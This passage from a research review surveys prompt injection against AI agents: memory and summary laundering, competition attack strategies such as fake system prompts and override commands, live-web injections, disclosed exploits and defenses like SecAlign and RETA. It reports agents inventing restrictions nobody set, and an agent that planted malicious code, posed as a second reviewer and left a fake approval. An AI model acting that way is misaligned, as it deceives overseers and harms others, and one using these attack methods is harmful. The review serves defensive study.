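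A model can have a low rate of false authority because it stores few claims. GPT-5.5 gave false authority to 5.2% of the unauthorized claims, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also stored far fewer of them (11.2% against 39.4%). Instructions can also lower the rate. When told to keep the claim, models gave it false authority in 55.8% of cases. When also told to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, they did so in 9.9% of cases and stored about as many claims.

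Zhan and colleagues then supplied the memories themselves and counted the actions that followed:

| Memory given to the agent | Unauthorized actions | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source and a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

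In the first row, the agents could not distinguish the two cases once the source was gone. Describing the source in words helped only a little, as "requester-reported" had with Qwen2.5-14B. A label stating what the claim could authorize worked much better. But the researchers supplied these labels, and their policy never let tool output authorize an action on its own. A company that records approvals in a database would need a different policy for that tool.

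### Permissions and restrictions that agents invent

An agent's notes can also contain permissions that nobody gave or claimed to have given. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes this as memory creating authority that is absent from the underlying history. The agent can make this error on its own, without an attacker.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) looked for such errors in *compaction*, where a model summarizes its own work and the harness discards the longer history. The next instance of the model, called the successor, started with only the system prompt and this summary. Chu kept a separate ledger of the real permissions and looked for statements in the summaries that contradicted it.

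Unsupported restrictions and false approvals were uncommon in the summaries. In one set of tasks that Chu held out while developing the method, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 2.4% from gpt-oss-20b. They confirmed a false approval in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. Of 42 summaries with false approvals across all the held-out tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had since withdrawn. Another 21 followed a remark from a person with no authority to approve the action, much like the claim in the refund email.

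To test whether these statements affected behavior, Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction and reran the successor with neutral filler in place of the unsupported sentences.

| Sentence replaced | Behavior counted | Original summary | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported restriction, development tasks | Asking for confirmation | 251 of 256 runs | 151 of 256 |
| Unsupported restriction, held-out tasks | Asking for confirmation | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 |
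| False approval that Chu planted, development tasks | Taking the tempting action | 53 of 142 | 1 of 142 |
| False approval that the agent wrote, held-out tasks | Acting without permission | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 |

The second row shows Chu's main prespecified test, which found no significant effect (p = 0.58). A follow-up on new instances of the tasks gave 121 and 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027), but that result depended heavily on a few task templates. A further planned check gave 118 and 107 of 136 runs (p = 0.11). The evidence that unsupported restrictions changed behavior on held-out tasks is therefore weak.

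The planted approval had a far larger effect, but this doesn't show that successors generally obey false permissions and disregard false restrictions. The two tests used different tasks, and replacing restrictions also made a large difference on the development tasks. The fourth row is a fairer comparison because it comes from held-out tasks, and it points the same way. However, Chu chose to pool those results after seeing them, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

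What the successor still knew after the edit helps explain the contrast. A false approval gave it a reason to act, and deleting the approval removed that reason. Most of the held-out restrictions began when the first agent asked for approval to act on the wrong target. The system rejected the request, and the rejection became a general rule in the summary. Deleting the rule didn't tell the successor which target was allowed, so it often asked about a wrong one again. When Chu replaced the restriction with the true permission, including the allowed target, requests for confirmation fell to 43 of 148 runs.

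Adding correct information doesn't always undo a false approval. When Chu left the planted approval in place and appended the true permissions to the summary, successors still took the tempting action in 42 of 142 runs, down from 53.

Vague rules also led agents to invent restrictions. The original system prompt said only that some actions need approval. Chu replaced this with a sentence requiring approval only where the rules or the user's request call for it. The share of held-out summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for approvals that the ledger did require barely changed.

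These experiments used small open-weight models and synthetic tasks. The problem may extend beyond these settings, since Chu cites an OpenAI report of a training case in which a successor followed restrictions its predecessor had invented.

### When a summary removes an injection

Summarizing can also protect later agents by leaving an attack out. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique string in each injection and tracked it through four stages: the first agent reads it, that agent writes it to memory, a second agent reads it there, and it appears in an outgoing message. An ordinary attack success rate measures only the last stage, so it can't show whether the first agent removed the injection or the second one refused to act on it.

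In the main relay test, the first agent summarized a web page containing an injected command, and the second used that summary to send a report. The injected string reached memory in all 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini, all 8 with DeepSeek Chat, and 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini. It never reached memory in 40 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whenever the string reached memory, it also reached an outgoing message.

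Wang concludes that having a Claude model do the summarizing protects the agents after it. The same model may offer less protection when it reads memory that another model wrote. In a small pilot with PDF documents, GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 read it, and the attack succeeded in 2 of 3 runs. That would fit the idea that agents trust stored notes more than web pages, but three runs are too few to establish it.

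The 40 blocked runs don't show that Claude recognized an attack, because a good summary of a web page would leave out an unrelated command and a random string anyway. Zhan and colleagues likewise found that omission was the most common outcome for outside claims. Omission is much less likely to stop the refund email, because a summary of a refund request should mention whether anyone approved it. Tracking a false but relevant claim in the same way would be a harder test.

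DeepSeek Chat followed none of the 24 injections that Wang placed in memory before the task began, but all 8 that arrived in tool results. Wang suggests that the model trusts memory less than tool results. But in the relay test, the second DeepSeek agent also read the injection from memory, and every attack succeeded. This makes the first result hard to interpret, though the wording of the stored note may matter more than the fact that it came from memory.

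### Instructions that the agent assembles

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, groups failures of this kind into three categories:

- *Unvalidated trust inheritance*: one component accepts another's output without checking it.
- *Interpretation-driven assembly*: a model infers a plan from indirect cues and acts on it as though someone had asked for it.
- *State and memory effects*: a directive stays in the conversation and influences later responses.

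A monitor that accepts a bare "authorized" from a summarizer fits the first category. Schwarz's evidence is limited because the tests were text-only, and the models had no tools and could take no actions. Where a pattern involved an earlier component, such as software that reads text from images, Schwarz gave the model text that the component might have produced. Some of the 41 patterns in the catalog had no test. The categories are useful for describing failures, but the tests can't show how often those failures occur in working agents.

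*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that tool-using agents can assemble malicious instructions from separate pieces. The researchers split each instruction into incomplete pieces and spread them through long retrieved text, which also prompted the agent to combine them. A search program revised the pieces based on each agent's responses. Across seven models, these attacks succeeded in 61.4% of cases, compared with 32.8% for complete instructions refined by a similar search. Rates for individual models ranged from 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 91.4% for Gemma-4-31B.

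Split instructions succeeded in only 5.1% of cases when the program didn't revise the pieces. On four models chosen because they had shown the largest gains, split instructions succeeded in 75.3% of cases with the long text and never succeeded without it. Complete instructions placed in equally long text succeeded in 25.3% of cases.

The attacks also worked when the pieces arrived in separate tool results, with average success rates of 40.7% and 47.6% for two lengths of text. A filter that checks one result at a time may find no complete instruction to block, because the agent combines the pieces itself, as it does with documents that support one another. If the agent writes the combined instruction into its notes, a later reader will find a single sentence in the agent's own words, and a record of its sources would have to list every piece.

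## Exploitation in competitions and deployed systems

While researchers chose the injections in most of the experiments so far, people who attack agents for prize money, or who want to influence the agents that visit their websites, choose their own. They use forged formats, reasons that fit the task and plain override commands, often in the same message. The evidence doesn't show that any of these works best overall.

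### The public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. It designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

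Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent already working on an ordinary task. The participant could fill in one part of the material the agent had just read, such as a comment in a code file or the body of an email. In one scenario, the user asked whether any emails were urgent. The participant controlled a marketing email in the inbox and had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

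In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed it from the user.

Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called ordinary tools (4.8%) than against agents that operated a graphical interface (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

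These rates average over everything participants tried, including novices' first efforts. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A skilled attacker with a tested message could do much better than the average. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, even though participants could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and faced no separate filters.

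### Success by strategy

To find out which methods worked, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each submission. They grouped the descriptions into 27 strategies and labeled every attempt with the ones it used. The table shows 11 of the strategies, sorted by what they mainly rely on.

| Mainly relies on | Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Fake reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
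| Form | Fake boundaries between parts of the prompt | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Form | Fake messages from the user or assistant | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Form | Forged output from a tool or service | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Form | Fake system prompt | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Form | Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Coherence | A reason for the action | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Coherence | Invented approval from other people | 15,137 | 3.5% |
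| Coherence | Embedding in legitimate content | 103,305 | 3.4% |
| Coherence | Presenting the action as a prerequisite | 41,416 | 3.1% |
| Force | Explicit command to override the rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |

Explicit override and embedding in legitimate content have the same success rate, so these figures don't support a simple claim that coherent injections work better than forceful ones. The competition was not a controlled comparison, so the figures also don't refute the finding by Hofer and colleagues that GPT-5 resisted coercive injections better than those that fit the task.

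The average attempt had four labels, so one message could count toward both override and legitimate content. Each strategy's row therefore partly reflects the other strategies participants combined with it.

Participants also chose their own targets, which can reverse the ranking of attack types. Suppose task-fitting messages succeed 10% of the time against a weak model and 2% against a strong one, while override commands succeed 8% and 1% of the time. Task-fitting messages work better against both models, but if participants aim 80% of their override commands at the weak model and only 40% of their task-fitting messages, the overall success rates are 6.6% for override commands and 5.2% for task-fitting messages. The real models' success rates differed by a factor of 17, so even a modest difference in targets could hide or create a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point.

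Differences in attackers' skill may also distort the figures. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and a strategy can look effective because skilled attackers preferred it.

The scenarios also limited the comparison. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's current task and left it to future work to vary how closely the two matched. The override commands in this contest therefore asked for something that fit the task to some degree, so the results can't show how well such commands would work if they asked for something unrelated.

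Researchers could get a better answer from the same data by comparing strategies within each combination of model, scenario and participant. A breakdown by model family partly does this, and it shows that fake reasoning was among the three most successful strategies for OpenAI's models, for Claude and for the open-weight models. This agrees with the role-confusion experiments and is striking because Gray Swan had turned off reasoning in most of the models. However, the mix of scenarios and participants could still have differed between strategies.

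### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Each model received nearly the same texts, which removes the effect of participants' choice of model. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5.

Attacks that had beaten a resistant model transferred best to other models. The 44 that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates of 44–81%, while none of those that succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions.

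The strategies that transferred best all imitate a format. Text written as a tool call, fake boundaries and fake messages each transferred at around 30%, and fake reasoning at 27%. However, the rerun included only attacks that had already worked once, and most of those attacks came from weaker models.

The researchers then looked for groups of nearly identical messages that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest had 63 attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other groups used formal documents that claimed to replace the normal guidelines, conspicuously formatted rules, or invented modes of behavior. Only the fifth began with ordinary content, such as a job application.

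Injections that rely on form are easier to reuse, because an attacker can paste the same fake control panel into an email, a code comment or a product review, while an injection that works by fitting the task has to change with the task. A search for nearly identical wording would therefore miss a successful task-fitting strategy, so the five groups are better evidence of which attacks are easy to reuse than of which are most effective.

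### Injections on the live web

Website owners usually can't see what task a visiting agent is doing, so they have reason to prefer reusable text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for such text in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

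They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, searched every page for them, and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

Site operators placed 78% of these injections, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.4%. The injections were repetitive enough that 54 templates covered 95% of them. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, often because they were in technical headers that a browser receives but doesn't display.

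The table shows the purposes of the injections and how many used what Khodayari and colleagues call authority pressure. An injection can have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | With authority pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or disrupt the agent's output | 8,894 | 6% |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 10% |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 19% |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 64% |
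| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 20% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0% |

Many of the people who injected text were defending their sites against automated visitors, and almost none were trying to steal data. Claims of authority usually reinforced a command instead of replacing it. One exception was a site that declared on 540 pages that it was the authoritative source on its subject and that the model should trust no other.

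Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to override the agent's task directly. This figure is largely a result of their search method, which could find only pages containing a known phrase, and many of those phrases were override commands. A shop page that falsely promises refunds, or a review that presents a harmful action as a step in the purchase, would contain none of these phrases. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed implicit injections. Their study therefore shows that crude injections are in use, but not how common they are compared with injections that fit the page.

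Some of the injections had a purpose that fit the setting they appeared in, even if their wording did not. For instance, 48 were meant to promote a job candidate to an automated hiring system, and 502 were meant to force a positive review.

The researchers also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each with a different injection and presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%).

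| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues explain that a model reading HTML can see that a passage is hidden or sits in a comment, while in plain text the same passage looks like part of the article. A document's form can therefore help a model recognize an injection as well as mislead it, and a tool that simplifies pages may remove the clues. The high error rates for HTML and raw responses complicate the comparison, since a model that produces no output can't follow an injected instruction. The snapshot is a fairer comparison with plain text because few of those runs failed.

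These rates are for writing a summary, so they don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and complied anyway.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities and an attack on real targets

Willison (2026), a software developer who records prompt injection cases on his blog, describes several attacks on products in use. Most were demonstrations by researchers, and the accounts of the first two below report no victims.

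In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a website could make Claude reveal what it remembered about a user. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by limiting which web addresses Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's site showed Claude a notice that appeared to come from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from abuse. According to the notice, AI assistants had to identify their users by following a series of links before they could continue. The links Claude chose spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

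The notice exploited both weaknesses by looking like a familiar security check and presenting the disclosure as a condition for reading the page. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had made a similar mistake in the TRAP benchmark, when it accepted a supposed website policy. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself. It stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages, a fix that works no matter how convincing a notice is.

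Håkon Måløy demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that can spread between documents. An attacker hides instructions in a file that someone later uses as source material for a new document. Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the user's request, change the new document accordingly, and copy the hidden instructions into it. The new document can then spread the attack without the original file. Because the instructions are now in a colleague's document, they seem to come from a trustworthy author. Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days to respond, but when Willison wrote about the attack in late July, no fix covered the whole class of attacks.

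In a third case, an AI agent attacked real targets. From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of models that had internet access, with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. In the most serious incident, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the test.

The agent proposed the code as a bug fix. It also hid an injection for coding agents in a bug report, disguising the harmful command as a step for reproducing the problem. When someone warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It had planned to wait a few minutes so the accounts wouldn't seem coordinated. It also left a fake automated message telling the next AI agent that the change had been approved.

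The same methods make the refund email hard to reject: a request that fits the task, a false approval, and several sources that secretly have one author. AISI said the attempts failed and it knew of no real-world harm, although one outside user who tested the code briefly gave the agent access to an isolated test environment. The case shows that a capable model may combine these methods on its own initiative. It is not evidence that they work on other agents, since Willison's account mentions no agent that followed the injection.

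Willison also describes a forgery that starts from genuine reasoning. Some companies return a model's reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, which customers can send back. Researchers got one model to reason about sending data to an outside server, then gave the encrypted block to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. The attacker needs direct access to the model's interface, so a stranger's email couldn't do this. The researchers could no longer run their attacks after they informed the companies. The result suggests that real reasoning tags add to an instruction's influence, although text that only sounds like reasoning can work without them.

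### Deployed agents that resisted

Some recent agents have withstood many injection attempts. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret, but nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. His instructions told the agent never to reveal credentials, run commands or change its own files because of an email. That rule suits an assistant that doesn't need to do those things, but an equivalent rule against payments would stop the clerk's agent from doing its job.

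Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the three newest Claude models it tried. When n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But attempts within one scenario are probably similar, and counting each scenario as a single attempt raises the limit to about 4%.

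Weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude unpacked an archive and then ran ordinary code that accidentally loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison agreed with a reader that this wasn't a typical prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction. The attack is closer to the false database records described earlier, because in both cases the agent does its own task in an environment that an outsider has altered.

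### Success rates published by AI companies

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

A single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were broken early while others resisted all 100 attempts. These multi-attempt rates better measure the risk from an attacker who can send an agent many emails.

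The success of an attack also depends on the task and the safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

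For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used a newer benchmark because its models had nearly reached the limit of the old one. TechFeed describes 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, developed with Gray Swan, AISI and its American counterpart. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
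|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on a browser agent in 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the same 3/n rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios, and this estimate doesn't cover different scenarios that an attacker might design.

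OpenAI has published less detail. VentureBeat compared the companies' documents and found that the GPT-5.5 card gave one score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct attempts to break the instruction hierarchy. We can't compare the 97.13% with Anthropic's figures without knowing the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

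Independent tests show much larger differences between models. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such results in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's.

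Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. This is surface-form trust, and it fits the competition's findings about fake formats, but it is one expert's impression. The published rates can't confirm it because they combine all kinds of injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan takes the attacks for its tests from its public contests, which it relaunched for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. If Gray Swan randomly assigned each participant a model, a scenario and a strategy, the next contest could measure whether injections work better by faking their form or by fitting the task.

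## What defenses show about the two weaknesses

Defenses provide better evidence than overall attack success rates about why agents obey injected text, because each defense changes a particular signal. If software clearly marks outside text and the agent stops obeying it, the lack of a clear mark was probably part of the problem. If the agent keeps obeying, either the mark was too weak or the cause lies elsewhere. The result also depends on which attacks are tested, since a defense may stop familiar injections just by recognizing them.

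### Marking outside text

The spotlighting defense alters tool results to show where they came from, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model how to treat the marked text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result, which it leaves unchanged. Spotlighting should work if agents lose track of which text came from outside, and sandwiching should work if they lose track of their task.

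Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested Spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo with *adaptive* attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defended agent responds. A language model proposed injections, the researchers scored the agent's response to each, and the model rewrote the most promising ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Participants in a public contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

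Sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request, offers little protection against a harmful instruction framed as a step toward fulfilling that request. One injection that got past it presented the harmful action as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two defenses on small models. On Qwen3-4B, Spotlighting lowered the average success rate of six adaptive attacks from 32.1% to 28.3%, while sandwiching lowered it to 16.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 14.2% to 12.5% with Spotlighting and to 7.1% with sandwiching. Reminding these models of the task helped more than marking the source, which fits the role-probe finding that tags have only a weak effect on how a model represents text.

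Role embeddings put the mark in the model's input instead of the text. A model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. Developers can add a second vector that represents the role:

x_t = E(token_t) + R(role_t)

E gives the usual embedding of token t, and R gives the vector for its role. Every word of an email then carries the tool role, and the sender can't change it. This should help if a tag fails because its influence fades over a long passage, but it may not if the model has learned that style is a better guide than the tag to who is speaking. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by applying role probes to the same model with and without role embeddings.

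### Training models to ignore injected commands

StruQ and SecAlign change the model instead of the text. StruQ separates the request from the data with reserved delimiters and trains the model to follow only the request. SecAlign teaches a preference between two answers:

1. Developers take an ordinary task and insert a command into its data. Call the result x.
2. They pair it with two answers. One, y⁺, does the user's task, and the other, y⁻, obeys the inserted command.
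3. They adjust the model to favor y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than it did before training.

The third step commonly uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β sets how strongly each preference counts, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely than the original model did.

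After this training, models still gave text authority because of its form. Rewording a command shouldn't restore its effect on a model that judges commands by where they appear, but Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, from 2% to 96% by adapting the attacks. Their attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating a system prompt, although the goal there was only to make the model print a fixed phrase.

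These rates show that a determined attacker can find effective wording that the fixed tests missed. They don't predict how often a stranger's email would succeed, because the researchers could try many versions and watch the results.

He and colleagues found a smaller but similar gap. The table shows average attack success rates for Qwen3-4B, with their method, RETA, in the last row.

| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
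|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard, a classifier that flags injections | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON, which compares two runs | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

PIGuard stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but gave no protection once the attacker adapted, as one would expect if it had learned only what known attacks look like. MetaSecAlign kept more of its advantage against adaptive attacks, so its training seems to have taught the model something more general.

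However, the adaptive attacks in this comparison were fairly weak. On the undefended model, they succeeded no more often than the fixed ones, even though He and colleagues had chosen 40 test cases in which that model was already vulnerable. This may partly explain why MetaSecAlign's attack success rate was 12.5% here and 96% in the earlier study, which also used a different test setup.

Training can also reduce one kind of obedience without improving judgment. SecAlign-70B, for example, sent more unauthorized replies to ordinary business emails than the model it was trained from. Nguyen and colleagues tested three added defenses in their command-line benchmark, and only MetaSecAlign measurably improved security. The other two controlled permissions outside the model. The benchmark used a fixed collection of attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the training generalizes. The instruction-hierarchy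 training by Wallace and colleagues improved resistance to jailbreaks missing from its training data, which is evidence of some generalization but not of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't necessarily help. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on injections from an automated attacker rewarded only for success. The attacker kept reusing two templates, and after training, one family of attacks that the model hadn't seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

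### Checking each action against the user's task

An attacker can reword an injection in many ways but can't change what the user asked for. A defense could therefore check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, instead of whether a tool result looks suspicious. If agents fail because they never make this check, teaching them to make it should protect them against injections with unfamiliar wording.

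MELON makes the comparison indirectly. It runs the agent normally, then again with the user's task replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs is suspicious because it doesn't depend on the user's task. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON in 76% of cases without using knowledge of how it worked, and in 95% with that knowledge. One successful injection included an instruction to ignore the harmful request if the model's task was to summarize. The refund email could pass without such an instruction, because the agent pays the refund only because the clerk asked it to handle refunds, and the payment would therefore be missing from the second run.

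RETA trains the agent to make the comparison itself, in written reasoning before each action. He and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. An attacker model writes injections against an undefended agent, and the researchers keep those that work. The attacker also earns a reward for new strategies, to avoid the repetition in the pilot experiment. Another model describes each strategy and scores how well the existing collection explains it, from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 minus that score.
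2. The researchers take runs in which the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The undefended model rewrites each run so that the agent reasons about the injection, rejects it and still finishes the user's task. The agent then learns from these examples.
3. The agent practices on complete tasks that contain the collected injections. It earns rewards for avoiding the attacker's goal, for completing the user's task and for sound reasoning.

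A judge model checks that the agent's reasoning identifies any text in the latest tool result meant to divert the agent, and that the planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone, not from instructions in the tool results.

Adaptive attacks had the lowest average success rate against RETA on both models, at 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The samples were small, with six attacks on 40 cases giving 240 attempts per model. On Qwen, 7 attempts succeeded against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign. On Llama, the counts were 9 and 12, a difference of only three successful attempts. The agent on Qwen3-4B also completed fewer user tasks during adaptive attacks with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%).

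An experiment that added the reasoning separately gives better evidence about causes. Training Qwen3-4B on attack examples without the reasoning lowered the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, while training with the reasoning lowered it to 4.2%. This supports the idea that agents often fail to compare an action with the task, although any extra reasoning might have helped. Having the agent reason at the same length about something else would test that possibility. Against an adaptive attack, successes fell only from 16 to 11 out of 40, too small a difference to rely on.

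In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that the injected goal was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. In the others, it rejected information that the user's task required, so it left the task unfinished.

The second kind of failure is hard to avoid in the refund case, because an agent that took every detail of its actions from the clerk's request couldn't pay anyone. If the agent may take those details from the inbox, the stranger's email can supply them as easily as a genuine one, and the payment looks like what the clerk wanted. A task check is therefore good at catching actions unrelated to the task, but it can't verify the facts behind a relevant action.

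### Checking a claim against another source

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also tested defenses against their false database records, such as the entry for a nonexistent security function. A warning should help if agents had accepted these records because nobody had told them to be careful, but if they lacked evidence against the records, they would need another source.

| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
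| Warnings in the system prompt to distrust and verify tool results | No measurable effect |
| A follow-up asking the model to review its evidence | Models questioned 73–100% of false records, but true records just as often |
| A follow-up naming the record that might be false | Models caught 97–100% of false records |
| An earlier snapshot of the database | Exposed newly added records, but models still accepted altered ones 97–100% of the time |
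| A second tool that searched the source code | Acceptance fell from 100% to 0–25% |
| Read-only access to the database | An attacker could no longer change records through the agent's connection |

The models acknowledged the system-prompt warnings in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. The general request to reconsider made them more skeptical but no better at telling true data from false, so an agent that used it to check refund approvals would also reject genuine ones. Naming the false record worked much better, but the defender must first identify that record, which is most of the problem.

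The second tool gave the models evidence they could use, because its search showed that the function didn't exist. Most answers pointed out the contradiction or rejected the record. The test was small, with ten trials for each of three models, and GPT-5-mini's 25% is two of eight valid trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0%, but four of its ten answers were mixed. In the main experiment, the researchers counted a mixed answer as trust if it accepted the false record, so by that rule Claude's rate could be as high as 40%.

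This result suggests that the models trusted the database partly because they had no competing source. They needed to see a clear contradiction, but they didn't need to learn to be suspicious in general. In the earlier test, the agent found only that the company's work records didn't mention the function, and it explained the gap away.

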